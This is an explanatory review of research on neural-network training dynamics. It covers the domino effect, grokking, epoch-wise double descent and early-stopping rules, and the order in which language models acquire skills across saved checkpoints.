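In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the roughly ten times expected under plain gradient descent. The network made little progress on the rarer task until it had finished learning the common one, and then it improved quickly. The researchers call this the domino effect.

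The explanation is the optimizer, Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients still move a useful distance. In the extreme version, called sign descent, every weight moves by the same amount, and the gradient determines only the direction. Suppose the gradient for one weight is 1.0 from the common task and −0.1 from the rare one. The sum is 0.9, so the weight moves exactly as it would without the rare task. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient is close to zero, so the −0.1 determines the direction and the weight moves by a full step. The network therefore learns the rare skill later, but as fast as it learned the common one.

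Liu and colleagues simulated a model in which each skill is a direction in a space of 1,000 weights. With plain gradient descent, the delay in learning the second skill grew in proportion to its rarity. With sign descent, the delay levelled off, so that even a very rare second skill took only about twice as long to learn as the first. Adam's results fell between the two.

They also propose a simpler model in which skills share a fixed capacity for learning. Each skill gets a share in proportion to its frequency multiplied by how much of it remains to be learned. If no capacity is wasted and learning one skill takes one unit of time, then learning two takes two units. The model shows how misleading the midpoint can be:

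| How much more common the first skill is | First skill at the midpoint | Second skill at the midpoint | Total time predicted by extending the second skill's progress in a straight line | Actual total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 84% | 16% | 6 units | 2 units |
| 100 times | 97% | 3% | 30 units | 2 units |

Someone who stopped training halfway would have concluded that the network was far from learning the second skill, but it needed only the same amount of training again.

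How cleanly the skills separate depends on their frequencies and on how they are spread over the weights. In simulations with more skills, the clear sequence appeared only when frequencies fell steeply from one skill to the next, and only for the first few skills. The others overlapped. Liu and colleagues set up four errors that counted towards the loss in the ratio 1,000:100:10:1. Sign descent reduced all four at the same pace when each error depended on its own weight, but one after another when each depended on a mixture of all four weights.

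Real networks seem to fall somewhere between learning skills independently and learning them strictly in turn. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on 500 parity tasks of decreasing frequency with several settings of Adam, the loss under the best settings fell at a rate between the predictions for these two cases. With the frequencies that Nam and colleagues used for their five parity tasks, the fifth skill would take 13 times as long to learn as the first if the skills were independent, but only 5 times as long in a strict sequence.

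A network may also be too small to learn every skill. In simulations with up to 100 skills and only 10 weights, improving one skill could damage another. Some skills never developed, some became worse than guessing, and some improved and then declined. Liu and colleagues conjecture that language models also have more skills to learn than they have room for. If so, a low score on a rare skill at a checkpoint could mean that the model has not learned the skill yet or that it never will.

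Skills can also develop in sequence because one depends on another, and Liu and colleagues observed the domino effect in such a case too. More examples of a skill should help the network learn it sooner if the delay is due to rarity, but they will probably help much less if the skill depends on another that the network still lacks.

### Grokking

The network in the parity experiment improved at something while it still lacked the hard feature. But in some tasks, every measure of performance stays flat for a long time before the network learns anything general. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which every answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 97, then 60 + 50 gives 13, and there are 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. A researcher can therefore train a network on some pairs and test it on the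 rest.

The network first memorises the training pairs, so its training loss falls almost to zero while it still fails on pairs it has not seen. Much later, sometimes after many times as many steps as memorisation took, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rises abruptly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues called this grokking. Early stopping would end such a run before the rise, and someone watching the training loss would also see no reason to continue.

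The length of the plateau depends on how the network is trained. Liu and colleagues trained networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Networks trained with sign descent generalised much sooner than those trained with Adam, and the delay almost disappeared. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can have an even larger effect.

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, tested this with a transformer of about 315,000 weights that learned to compute x + y, xy and x² + y², all as remainders after division by 97. Each task had its own final output layer, and the three shared the rest of the network. Xu trained the network on half the pairs of x and y, with five strengths of weight decay and three random starting points for each. The table gives the average step at which each task first reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs. The last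 column gives the longest gap in any single run between the first task to reach 90% and the last.

| Weight decay | Multiplication | Sum of squares | Addition | Longest gap in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15,300 | 18,433 | 21,133 | 12,600 |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,767 | 26,267 | 2,200 |
| 0.3 | 53,933 | 54,600 | 54,467 | 1,700 |
| 0.2 | 78,533 | 81,833 | 82,167 | 7,000 |
| 0.1 | 177,867 | 181,367 | 179,867 | 7,100 |

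Weight decay changed how long the network took to learn a task by about a factor of ten, while the choice of task usually made little difference. In all 12 runs with weight decay of 0.5 or less, the network learned the last task less than 9% later than the first.

Xu reports that the networks consistently learned multiplication first, then the sum of squares, then addition. Multiplication came first or tied for first in 14 of the 15 runs, but the full order held in only 6. Xu also trained networks on only addition and multiplication, and reports that multiplication was learned first in every run but one, where addition was 100 steps ahead. Yet at a weight decay of 0.1, the averages show addition being learned 866 steps earlier, which a single 100-step exception could not produce.

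The random starting point affected learning time more than the task did. With a weight decay of 1.0, the network took 13,900 steps to learn addition from one starting point and 30,500 from another, a larger difference than between any two tasks within a run. Someone who used the faster run to forecast the slower one would have given up on addition far too early.

In all 15 runs, every task was still below 90% accuracy at half the number of steps the slowest task needed to reach it. Someone who stopped training there would have found that the network had learned none of the three operations. If it had already memorised its training pairs, the training loss would have given no sign that anything was left to learn. Stopping later could have led to a different mistake. In the run with the widest gap, a checkpoint at step 20,000 would have passed a test of multiplication but failed on the other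 two tasks, which followed 4,800 and 10,500 steps later.

Xu trained networks without weight decay for between 50,000 and 250,000 steps. None of them generalised, and Xu concludes that weight decay is essential. Only the longer runs are reasonable evidence for this, since networks with a weight decay of 0.1 needed up to 232,400 steps to generalise.

Carrying these settings over to another experiment would be a mistake. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralGrok*, used a weight decay of only 0.001 on similar tasks, and when they raised it tenfold, the network could no longer even memorise its training data. The weight decay values may not be directly comparable, because optimizers apply weight decay differently.

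Zhou and colleagues trained a separate network for each operation. With ordinary training, the networks reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs after 1,280 steps for multiplication, 1,650 for addition and 4,330 for subtraction. So a network can learn multiplication faster than addition even when the tasks do not share a network. People would probably expect subtraction to be about as easy as addition and easier than multiplication, so human intuition is a poor guide to what a network will learn next.

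Their networks also became unstable after generalising. Under ordinary training, test accuracy swung between nearly 100% and less than 5%. A single checkpoint from one of these dips would suggest that the network had never learned the task, so it is safer to test several neighbouring checkpoints.

On a harder task, which combined five numbers, a network trained in the ordinary way neither memorised the training examples nor generalised within a million steps. The same kind of network learned the task when Zhou and colleagues rescaled every gradient to a fixed length. The failure under ordinary training therefore did not show that this kind of network was unable to learn the task.

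### What small synthetic tasks cannot show

The length of the delays in these experiments depends partly on choices the experimenters made. Parity of six bits would be harder to learn than parity of four, and a network can take longer to learn a skill that has a hundredth of the examples than one that has a tenth. The experiments are good evidence that a network can seem to have finished learning, or to be incapable of learning something, when neither is true. They don't show how often this happens in a language model, or how much such a model still has to learn halfway through training.

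The tasks also make it hard for the network to do well without learning every feature. In the parity experiment, each feature had its own output and was statistically independent of the other, so the network had to learn both. In natural data, an easy feature often predicts much the same thing as a hard one. For example, an image classifier can recognise many objects from texture alone and may never rely on shape. The late success on parity therefore does not guarantee that a network trained on natural data will eventually learn the harder features.

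Grokking experiments also repeat their data far more than language-model training usually does. Xu's network trained on about 4,700 pairs, in batches of 512, so a run of 30,500 steps went through the data more than 3,000 times. Language models are often trained on most of their text only once. With so little repetition, a long period of memorisation followed by sudden generalisation may be much less common, or may affect only the parts of the data that are repeated often.

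Results can change even between small networks, as they did when shortcut connections reversed the preference for colour over shape. Bebchuk and Shavit acknowledge this limit, comparing their findings to a cancer treatment that has cured mice. They describe extending the work to larger models and less discrete tasks as a research programme.

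## Image classifiers whose test error falls, rises and falls again

Grokking and the domino effect appear in tasks that researchers designed, but ordinary image classifiers can also improve after they seem to have finished learning. On some sets of photographs, a classifier's error on new images falls, rises and then falls again. Someone who stops training when the error starts to rise will miss the second fall. Whether this leaves them with a worse classifier depends largely on how many of the training labels are wrong.

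### Early stopping

A network that trains on the same examples many times eventually learns their quirks as well as their general patterns. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "dog", the network can memorize that label, which won't help it classify any other image. During this process, called overfitting, the error on the training examples keeps falling, but the error on new examples starts to rise.

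Early stopping is meant to keep a checkpoint from before this rise. The developer regularly measures the error on held-out examples, called the validation set, and ends training once that error stops falling.

The usual justification for early stopping is the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error from real patterns the network has not learned, and variance is the error from chance details of its training set. Training lowers the bias and raises the variance, so their sum should follow a U-shaped curve with a single best stopping point.

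Real curves are messier than this, and Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows one from a small network whose validation error dipped 16 times before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The first deep dip was at epoch 45 and the lowest at epoch 205. Training until epoch 400 instead of stopping soon after the first deep dip would have taken about seven times as long and lowered the error by 1.1%.

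Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules on 1,296 training runs covering 12 problems and 12 network designs. Some rules stopped training when the validation error rose a set percentage above its lowest value so far, and others when it had risen several times in a row. Slower rules led to about 4% lower error on average but took about four times as long. Depending on the rule, 59% to 80% of runs matched the lowest validation error found by any of the 14.

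On this evidence, waiting longer brings only a small gain. However, Prechelt compared each rule with the best of the 14 rules in the same run, so any improvement after all of them had stopped would not have counted. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with at most 32 hidden units.

### The second descent

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found late improvements in much larger networks. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs. Before training, they added label noise by giving some randomly chosen training images wrong labels, which stayed the same throughout training.

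With 20% label noise, the way test error changed during training depended on the size of the network. In small networks, it only fell. In medium-sized ones, which could barely fit all the training labels, it followed a U-shape, so early stopping gave the best result. In large ones, it fell, rose to a peak at about the time the network had fitted nearly all the training labels, and fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. A related pattern, model-wise double descent, appears when researchers compare fully trained networks of increasing size.

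Nakkiran and colleagues also found epoch-wise double descent in a simpler five-layer network and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They looked for it in several settings without added label noise but never found it. CIFAR-100 already contains many ambiguous or wrong labels, but these were apparently not enough to cause it.

### Growing capacity as an explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues explain both kinds of double descent with a quantity they call effective model complexity. It is the largest number of training examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly:

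EMC = max {n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε}

"Deep Double Descent" uses an ε of 0.1. Training for longer raises the EMC, because the network has more time to fit difficult examples. In a large network, the EMC therefore starts below the size of the training set and eventually exceeds it.

"Deep Double Descent" suggests that test error peaks when a network can only just fit its training set because there are then very few ways to fit it. Forcing the network to fit the wrong labels too distorts its predictions for other images. A network with more capacity can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find one in which the wrong labels do less damage. Theory supports this reasoning for linear models, but for deep networks it remains an intuition.

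*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) provides some further evidence that network size matters. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels went through a second descent only above a certain width. In narrower networks, neither test error nor training loss fell within 4,000 epochs. But a narrow network may also be too small to learn the features that would bring about a second descent, so this result does not establish the cause.

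The complexity hypothesis is also difficult to refute, because under it more training near the crossing point might either raise or lower the test error. That is still a reason to be careful with a checkpoint that has only just fitted its training data.

### Features with separate stopping times

In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) attribute epoch-wise double descent to features being learned at different speeds. They argue that each feature has its own U-shaped error curve and its own best stopping time, and that the test error is the sum of these curves. The network can already be overfitting a fast feature when it has barely begun to learn a slow one.

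They derive this for linear regression with noisy labels, where inputs that vary more are learned faster. Let u be the share of the distance to its correct value that a feature's weight still has to cover. The feature then adds approximately this much to the test error:

A·u² + B·(1 − u)²

Here A is the error from ignoring the feature, and B is the variance of the label noise divided by the number of training examples. The first term shrinks as the network learns the feature, and the second grows as the weight fits the label noise. The sum is lowest when u = B/(A + B).

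Suppose two features each have A = 1 and B = 0.5, and the network learns one 1,000 times as fast as the other. The table leaves out the error that no model could remove.

| Point in training | Error from fast feature | Error from slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| First dip | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Peak | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| Second dip | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
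| End | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Stopping at the first dip in test error would give a worse model than training to the end. The best checkpoint would come about 1,000 times later than that dip.

With everything else fixed, whether to stop training at the first dip depends on the noise, B. If B is below about 0.065, the slow feature improves faster than the fast one overfits, so there is no peak between the dips. If B is between about 0.065 and 0.71, stopping at the first dip is a mistake, because the finished model is better. If B is above about 0.71, the finished model is worse than the one at the first dip, so it is better to stop there.

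The regression model has far more examples than weights, so it cannot fit all the noisy labels, yet its test error can fall twice. A second descent therefore doesn't require a model that can fit the whole training set. Heckel and Yilmaz also measured variance in a five-layer image network and found that it kept rising throughout training. In accounts of model-wise double descent, by contrast, variance rises and then falls as networks get larger.

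*Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2024) extended the analysis to two-layer linear networks. How fast such a network learns a pattern depends on how much the input varies and how strongly it is related to the output. Differences in either can separate the U-shaped curves. The paper leaves open whether deeper networks have further causes of double descent.

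### A model with two learning speeds

In *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021) tested the same idea in a model with two groups of features. A fixed linear "teacher" produces noisy labels from hidden variables z. A linear "student" tries to predict the labels from only x = Fᵀz, where the matrix F stretches some directions and shrinks others. F scales directions by just two factors, σ₁ and σ₂, whose ratio κ is its condition number.

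The student's test error depends on just two quantities:

error = ½(1 + Q − 2R)

R measures how well the student's weights align with the teacher's, and Q measures how large the student's weights are after allowing for F. Learning a real pattern raises R, which lowers the error. Fitting noise raises Q without a matching rise in R. When the features differ enough in speed, learning the fast ones first lowers the error, overfitting them then raises it, and learning the slow ones later lowers it again.

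Pezeshki and colleagues used κ = 100 for their main comparison and said one group of features was learned 100 times faster than the other. But their equation multiplies training time by σ², because the variance of an input is the square of its scale, so the fast group is learned 10,000 times faster. A developer who sees the first group learned after one epoch should therefore expect the second at epoch 10,000 rather than epoch 100. They also tried κ = 100,000, which makes the speeds differ by a factor of 10 billion. The student then practically never learned the slow features, and its test error showed ordinary overfitting.

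They compared the teacher–student model with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise for 1,000 epochs, averaging over 50 random seeds. They varied the strength of weight decay. With strong weight decay, the network learned without much overfitting. With an intermediate amount, its test error fell and then rose, and with little weight decay it fell, rose and fell again. The teacher–student model produced the same three patterns.

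In the model, weight decay of strength λ acts much like a limit on training time. Weight decay and training time appear in the equations together as λ + 1/(ηt), where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. However long training lasts, the student behaves roughly as if it had stopped after 1/(ηλ) steps. With strong weight decay, this limit comes before the fast features overfit, and with intermediate weight decay, it comes after they overfit but before the student learns the slow features.

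The curves agree only in shape. Pezeshki and colleagues did not measure κ in photographs or identify which features ResNet-18 learned slowly. The capacity explanation predicts a similar pattern, because strong weight decay keeps a network from fitting wrong labels. Two learning speeds are enough to produce the pattern, but the comparison does not show that they produced it in ResNet-18.

### The range of noise in which early stopping misleads

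Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, asked how much label noise it takes for early stopping to pick the wrong checkpoint. They built a linear model in which noise affects only the fast features, so the slow ones stay informative. Depending on the noise and on the number of features per training example, its test error behaved in one of four ways:

| Course of the test error | Best checkpoint |
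|---|---|
| Falls throughout | The last |
| Falls, then rises and levels off | At the dip |
| Falls, rises, then falls below the first dip | The last |
| Falls, rises, then falls but stays above the first dip | At the first dip |

Double descent makes early stopping a mistake only in the third case. To see when this case occurs in practice, they trained ResNet-18 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 10% label noise, using ten random seeds for each combination.

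With no added label noise, test error fell throughout training at every width. Narrow networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level. At standard width, the last checkpoint was the best when 2.5% to 5% of the labels were noisy, even though the error rose temporarily. At almost one and a half times that width, this held up to 7.5% noise. At 10% noise, test error at both widths still fell a second time, but not as low as at the first dip, so early stopping gave the better model.

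The lower end of the range is unclear because at 2.5% noise the peak was no larger than the random jitter in the error. The upper end probably depends on how the network is trained. Nakkiran and colleagues point to runs with 10% label noise that ended with a lower error than at the first dip. They trained their ResNets with Adam, while Stephenson and Lee used stochastic gradient descent. A developer therefore can't safely apply these percentages to another network.

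The complexity hypothesis allows the error to rise near the crossing point but does not require it to. Stephenson and Lee take it to predict double descent at every noise level, so they overstate the tension between the hypothesis and their results. Nakkiran and colleagues also concluded that early stopping helps only networks that can barely fit their training data. Stephenson and Lee's results do count against this, because at 10% noise early stopping also helped wide networks with ample capacity.

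### Changing how fast features are learned

If differences in learning speed cause double descent, removing those differences should remove the second descent. Heckel and Yilmaz tried this with a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Their measurements indicated that the final layer learned much faster than the earlier ones. When they gave the final layer a smaller learning rate, the second descent disappeared and the lowest test error fell. Using a smaller learning rate for the later half of ResNet-18's layers had a similar effect on the second descent.

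The two-feature example shows why this can improve the best checkpoint. If both features reached their lowest error at the same time, the total error would be 0.67, compared with 0.83 at the second dip. The experiments are good evidence that the timing of learning matters in image networks, but weaker evidence about particular features, because each layer contributes to many features.

Stephenson and Lee tried a more drastic change to the final layer. At each checkpoint of a ResNet-18, they left the earlier layers unchanged and replaced the final layer's weights with an estimate of the values that training would eventually reach. The second descent disappeared at every level of label noise they tested, from 0% to 40%. With noisy labels, the test error was also lower than after ordinary training. This suggests that the earlier layers of an unfinished network can contain useful information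 that its final layer does not yet use. A developer could use the same calculation to check whether a poor checkpoint is limited mainly by its final layer.

They also tried to remove the slow features. They split the training images into principal components, which range from broad patterns of light and colour to fine detail, and kept only the strongest 100, which carried 90% of the variance. With only these components, the test error no longer fell a second time. The network could still fit its training labels, so fitting them was not enough to cause the second descent.

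The network also became less accurate, as one would expect if the discarded detail was useful. Part of the drop in accuracy may have come from testing on images that kept all their detail and so no longer resembled the training images. The paper gives the label noise in this experiment as 10% in one place and 20% in another.

Another approach is to train the network more on slow features. In *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024) first train a network for a few epochs, then divide the images in each class into two groups according to the network's outputs. The group with the higher average loss should contain more images that depend on slow features. In CIFAR-10, these were often images in which the object was small or only partly visible. Nguyen and colleagues add a second copy of each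 image in this group and restart training from the beginning.

The method lowered the test error on all five image collections tested. The extra copies of images made training take 1.3 to 1.6 times as much computation. Duplicating random images helped considerably less, so longer training does not explain the whole gain.

This supports the view that ordinary training leaves some slow features poorly learned. It is weaker evidence about double descent, because Nguyen and colleagues designed the method for clean labels and compared the resulting classifiers instead of looking for a second descent. If many labels are wrong, the high-loss group would probably include many mislabelled images, and duplicating those could make overfitting worse. Nguyen and colleagues report promising results with label noise, but a developer would need to check this on their own data.

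### The measure that picks the checkpoint

Early stopping also requires choosing what to measure on the validation set. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may not have the highest accuracy. If a network starts assigning very high probability to a few wrong answers, its average loss can rise while its accuracy stays the same or improves.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared validation measures on 26 tabular datasets with small networks and on two image collections with ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18. They used each measure to choose a checkpoint in two ways. In the first, they trained for the full planned number of epochs and picked the checkpoint with the best validation score. In the second, they stopped once the score had gone 20 epochs without improving and picked the best checkpoint so far. They then calculated how far each chosen checkpoint's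 test score fell short of the best one reached at any time in the full run.

No measure was best in every setting. After a full run, selecting a model by the measure of final interest, such as accuracy, often worked as well as or better than selecting by validation loss. When the same measure also determined when to stop training, selecting by accuracy or a similar score could leave a larger shortfall. Using the same loss for training and validation helped only in some settings.

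A likely reason is that accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Accuracy can stay flat for 20 epochs while the network's probabilities keep improving, and under the rule they used, a tie did not count as an improvement. Such a plateau does no harm if the run is finished, because the later checkpoints are still available. Developers who have enough computing power to finish a run can therefore save its checkpoints and choose among them afterwards, which also protects them from stopping during a temporary rise in error. Whether to stop weak runs early to save computing power is a separate decision.

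The shortfalls are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the best test score among thousands of checkpoints is partly luck, and even an ideal selection method would usually fall short of it.

### Language models that see most data once

Double descent in image classifiers depends on training on the same wrong labels in every epoch until the network has fitted them. A language model trained on each text only once doesn't get this repetition, so its loss on each batch, measured before the weights change, is already a test on unseen text. In the regression formula, B also shrinks as the number of training examples grows, so less overfitting is possible.

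The direct evidence is limited but consistent with this. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers to translate between languages and found model-wise double descent but no epoch-wise double descent. They used at most 200,000 sentence pairs and 80,000 training steps, so the networks probably saw each pair many times. But they added no label noise in these experiments, and without label noise their image classifiers did not show epoch-wise double descent either.

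In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with scale. They argue that it has little direct relevance to practice, but credit research on it with useful by-products, including separate learning rates for different layers. Their observation concerns model size, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens during a single training run.

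Developers therefore have little reason to expect a language model's test loss to rise and then fall again during a single pass over its data. This is more plausible when a model makes many passes over a small data set with unreliable labels, as can happen in fine-tuning, but none of these experiments tested that.

If training makes only one pass through the data, there may be no overfitting for early stopping to detect. A developer who stops training because the validation loss has flattened may still lose slow features, since these can develop during a plateau, as they did in the mathematical models.

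## The order in which language models acquire skills across checkpoints

When a language model's loss has flattened, testing saved checkpoints of real runs, one skill at a time, is the most direct way to find out what it still has to learn. Researchers have done this with small tasks, pairs of sentences and single words. Different models acquire skills in broadly similar orders, so an evaluator can reasonably guess what an unfinished model will learn next. Predicting when it will learn a skill is much harder, and some skills fade after they appear.

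### A similar order in different models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues tested models on 91 small tasks, from copying a string to solving syllogisms. An answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly. The models range from 410 million to 13 billion parameters and come from the Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360 families. The researchers used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from all 300 billion for Pythia. The text refers to nine models, but the main table compares ten, which gives 45 pairs.

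The models first learned to copy and, in simple cases, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change letters to upper or lower case, and after that they learned word forms such as plurals. Translation and other tasks that need stored knowledge came later. Multi-step arithmetic and the harder combined tasks came last, if at all.

Liu and colleagues compared these orders using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With a threshold of 80% accuracy, the average correlation over the 45 pairs of models was 0.81. If no skills tied, two models would, on average, learn roughly four out of five pairs of skills in the same order. The correlation was highest, at 0.93, among the three larger OLMo models, and lowest, at 0.64, between the largest OLMo 2 and the smallest Pythia. It was 0.87 between two LLM360 models, Crystal and Amber, even though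 Crystal was trained on far more code.

Lucky guesses could distort some estimates of when a model acquires a skill. Three of the logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false questions each, and a model that guesses will get at least 10 right about 2% of the time. Over 20 independent checkpoints, it has about a one in three chance of scoring above 80% at least once. But when Liu and colleagues required three checkpoints in a row above 80%, the average agreement was still 0.79, so luck does not explain the result.

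The dates are also coarse, because skills that a model acquires between the same two checkpoints get the same date. Twenty checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens are about 50 billion tokens apart, although the paper gives the spacing as roughly 20 billion.

Agreement between models fell sharply under relative thresholds. It averaged 0.53 when a skill counted as learned at half the model's own best score, and 0.50 at four fifths. Between the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the largest OLMo 2, it fell below 0.1, compared with 0.66 under the absolute threshold. Agreement among the Pythia models remained fairly high, at 0.75 to 0.87 with the threshold at half the best score.

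A weak model can pass a relative threshold without real competence, but that is probably not the only reason for the drop. An absolute threshold puts all the skills a model never learns in one group at the end of the order, so if two models fail at the same hard tasks, their orders automatically match on those tasks. Part of the 0.81 may therefore reflect which skills a model can learn rather than when it learns them. An evaluator who finds a skill missing at a checkpoint usually needs to know whether the model will learn it later or never, and the shared order is less informative about that.

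### Combined skills and their parts

The same study tested whether models learn a combined skill only after its parts. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires adding "-ing" correctly and capitalizing the word. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than any of its parts. In 19 of the 22 exceptions they learned it before one part, and in the other three before both. The paper lists only 38 combined tasks and does not explain how it arrived at 76 cases.

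The 54 cases are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model never learns a combined task, the task automatically counts as coming no earlier than its parts. Twelve of the 38 combined tasks require writing a word backwards, which the models mostly failed to do throughout training. Ties also count in favour of the prediction, and widely spaced checkpoints produce many ties.

The three cases in which the combined task came before both parts may also be misleading. All three involve giving a first letter. In the paper's examples, the basic task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the combined tasks ask for the first letter of a single word. The combined task may have come first because its input was shorter. An evaluator who finds that a model lacks one part has some, but not conclusive, reason to expect the combined skill to come later.

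### Grammar levels off early

Language models learn grammar early and quickly. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They tested grammar with BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. All four models reached about 80% accuracy within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then barely improved.

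Average accuracy on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks kept rising until the end of the run. A developer who tracked only grammar would have concluded that learning was nearly over after a quarter of the training. We can't tell from these 17 tasks how common such late gains are, because Cheng and colleagues chose tasks on which at least one of their models eventually reached 80%.

Three of the four models had first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial symbols. One of these trained on formal logical derivations, and its average score on the 17 tasks reached 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model without this initial training. When a skill appears in one run may therefore be a poor guide to when it appears in another, even if the two models have the same design and train on the same text.

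These models finished with almost the same loss. The one that had practised logic averaged 87.4% on the tasks and one that had practised matching brackets averaged 80.3%, but both had a final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 11.07. The model trained only on text had a perplexity of 11.18, a difference in loss of about 0.01 nats.

### From word frequencies to longer phrases

Tests like these can find only the skills their designers thought of. Another approach is to track the probabilities a model assigns to the words of ordinary text. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, each time with different starting weights and data order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and measured each checkpoint's predictions for a million tokens of unseen text.

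After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models wrote were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, they generally completed sentences coherently. The models' predictions came closest to word frequencies at around step 1,000. Later they came closest to the statistics of two-word sequences, then three-, four- and five-word sequences in turn.

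Other kinds of language model go through the same phases. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which process text without standard attention. In each design, the match between the models' predictions and the statistics of short sequences peaked, then weakened as the match with longer sequences grew. Larger models moved further away from the statistics of short sequences.

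The evidence for a shared path is strong, but only at a coarse level. Word frequency, the statistics of short sequences, and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. A skill that affects one token in a thousand would barely change that figure, so models could go through identical phases and still acquire such skills at very different times.

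### When a model learns a word

Chang and colleagues also estimated when the models learned each of the million tokens in its context. They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token. They smoothed each surprisal curve and defined the age of acquisition as the first point where the curve had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest value.

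With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a surprisal of 15.6 bits. If a token's curve eventually falls to 3.6 bits, the model acquires the token when the curve passes 9.6 bits, halfway between the two. The model then gives the token a probability of only about 1 in 780, compared with 1 in 12 at its best. Because the threshold depends on how low each token's surprisal eventually falls, a model can acquire a token by this definition long before it predicts the token well.

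Like other measures that use relative thresholds, age of acquisition can also count a token as learned early when the model has hardly learned it at all. Chang and colleagues examined 122 examples that had some of the earliest ages of acquisition but were very unlikely given the preceding four tokens. In 96% of them, surprisal never improved on guessing by more than 5%.

Frequent tokens had earlier ages of acquisition, and the models were less likely to forget them. This fits the solvable models in which rare skills take longer to learn, but the definition of age of acquisition probably accounts for some of the effect. A model that predicts words from their frequency alone already has a surprisal of 4.6 bits for a word that makes up 4% of all text. An early age of acquisition for a frequent word may therefore reflect little more than the model having learned its frequency.

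Frequency also affects whether separate runs end up making the same predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, up to 410 million parameters. In that paper, "convergence" means agreement between runs that differ only in their random seed, not the time a model takes to learn something.

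The runs agreed at first because every untrained model gave all tokens nearly equal probabilities. Between steps 16 and 256, they became much more alike as they learned word frequencies. They then grew apart as they began to use context, until about step 2,000. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Liu and colleagues' checkpoints are too widely spaced to show these early phases, because 2,000 steps of Pythia's training cover only about 4 billion tokens.

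For rare tokens, the runs' predictions differed more after training than before it, even though their loss on those tokens fell. The runs agreed at first only because none of the models had learned anything yet. This result is a reason not to use one run to forecast another's predictions for rare words, such as technical terms. Comparisons between runs are safer for frequent words and function words such as "the" or "of".

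Chang and colleagues' five runs seem to agree much better, with surprisals correlating above 0.95 from step 1,000 onwards. The difference is at least partly due to the measure. A high correlation means the same tokens are easy or hard for both models, but the models can still give those tokens quite different probabilities.

Some evidence also suggests that models learn word forms before word meanings. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found that Pythia models began to prefer correct forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book", within about 100 million tokens, and that this preference levelled off at 1 to 10 billion tokens. They dated the learning of meaning to when the models' internal representations of words came to resemble their final state, which happened in Pythia only after 100 billion tokens.

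The evidence about when models learn what words mean is weak. In Olmo 3, the representations levelled off at about 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as in Pythia, but in both cases this was about a third of the way through the training data. The point at which they level off may therefore depend more on the length of the run and its learning-rate schedule than on how much text a model needs to learn what words mean.

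### Jumps beneath a smooth loss

Many of the surprisal curves for individual examples rise or fall suddenly, often at similar points in all five runs. For the median example, the curve from one run was closer to the same example's curve from another run than 99.93% of other examples' curves were. The runs used the data in different orders, so the text in a particular batch cannot explain why the changes happen at similar points.

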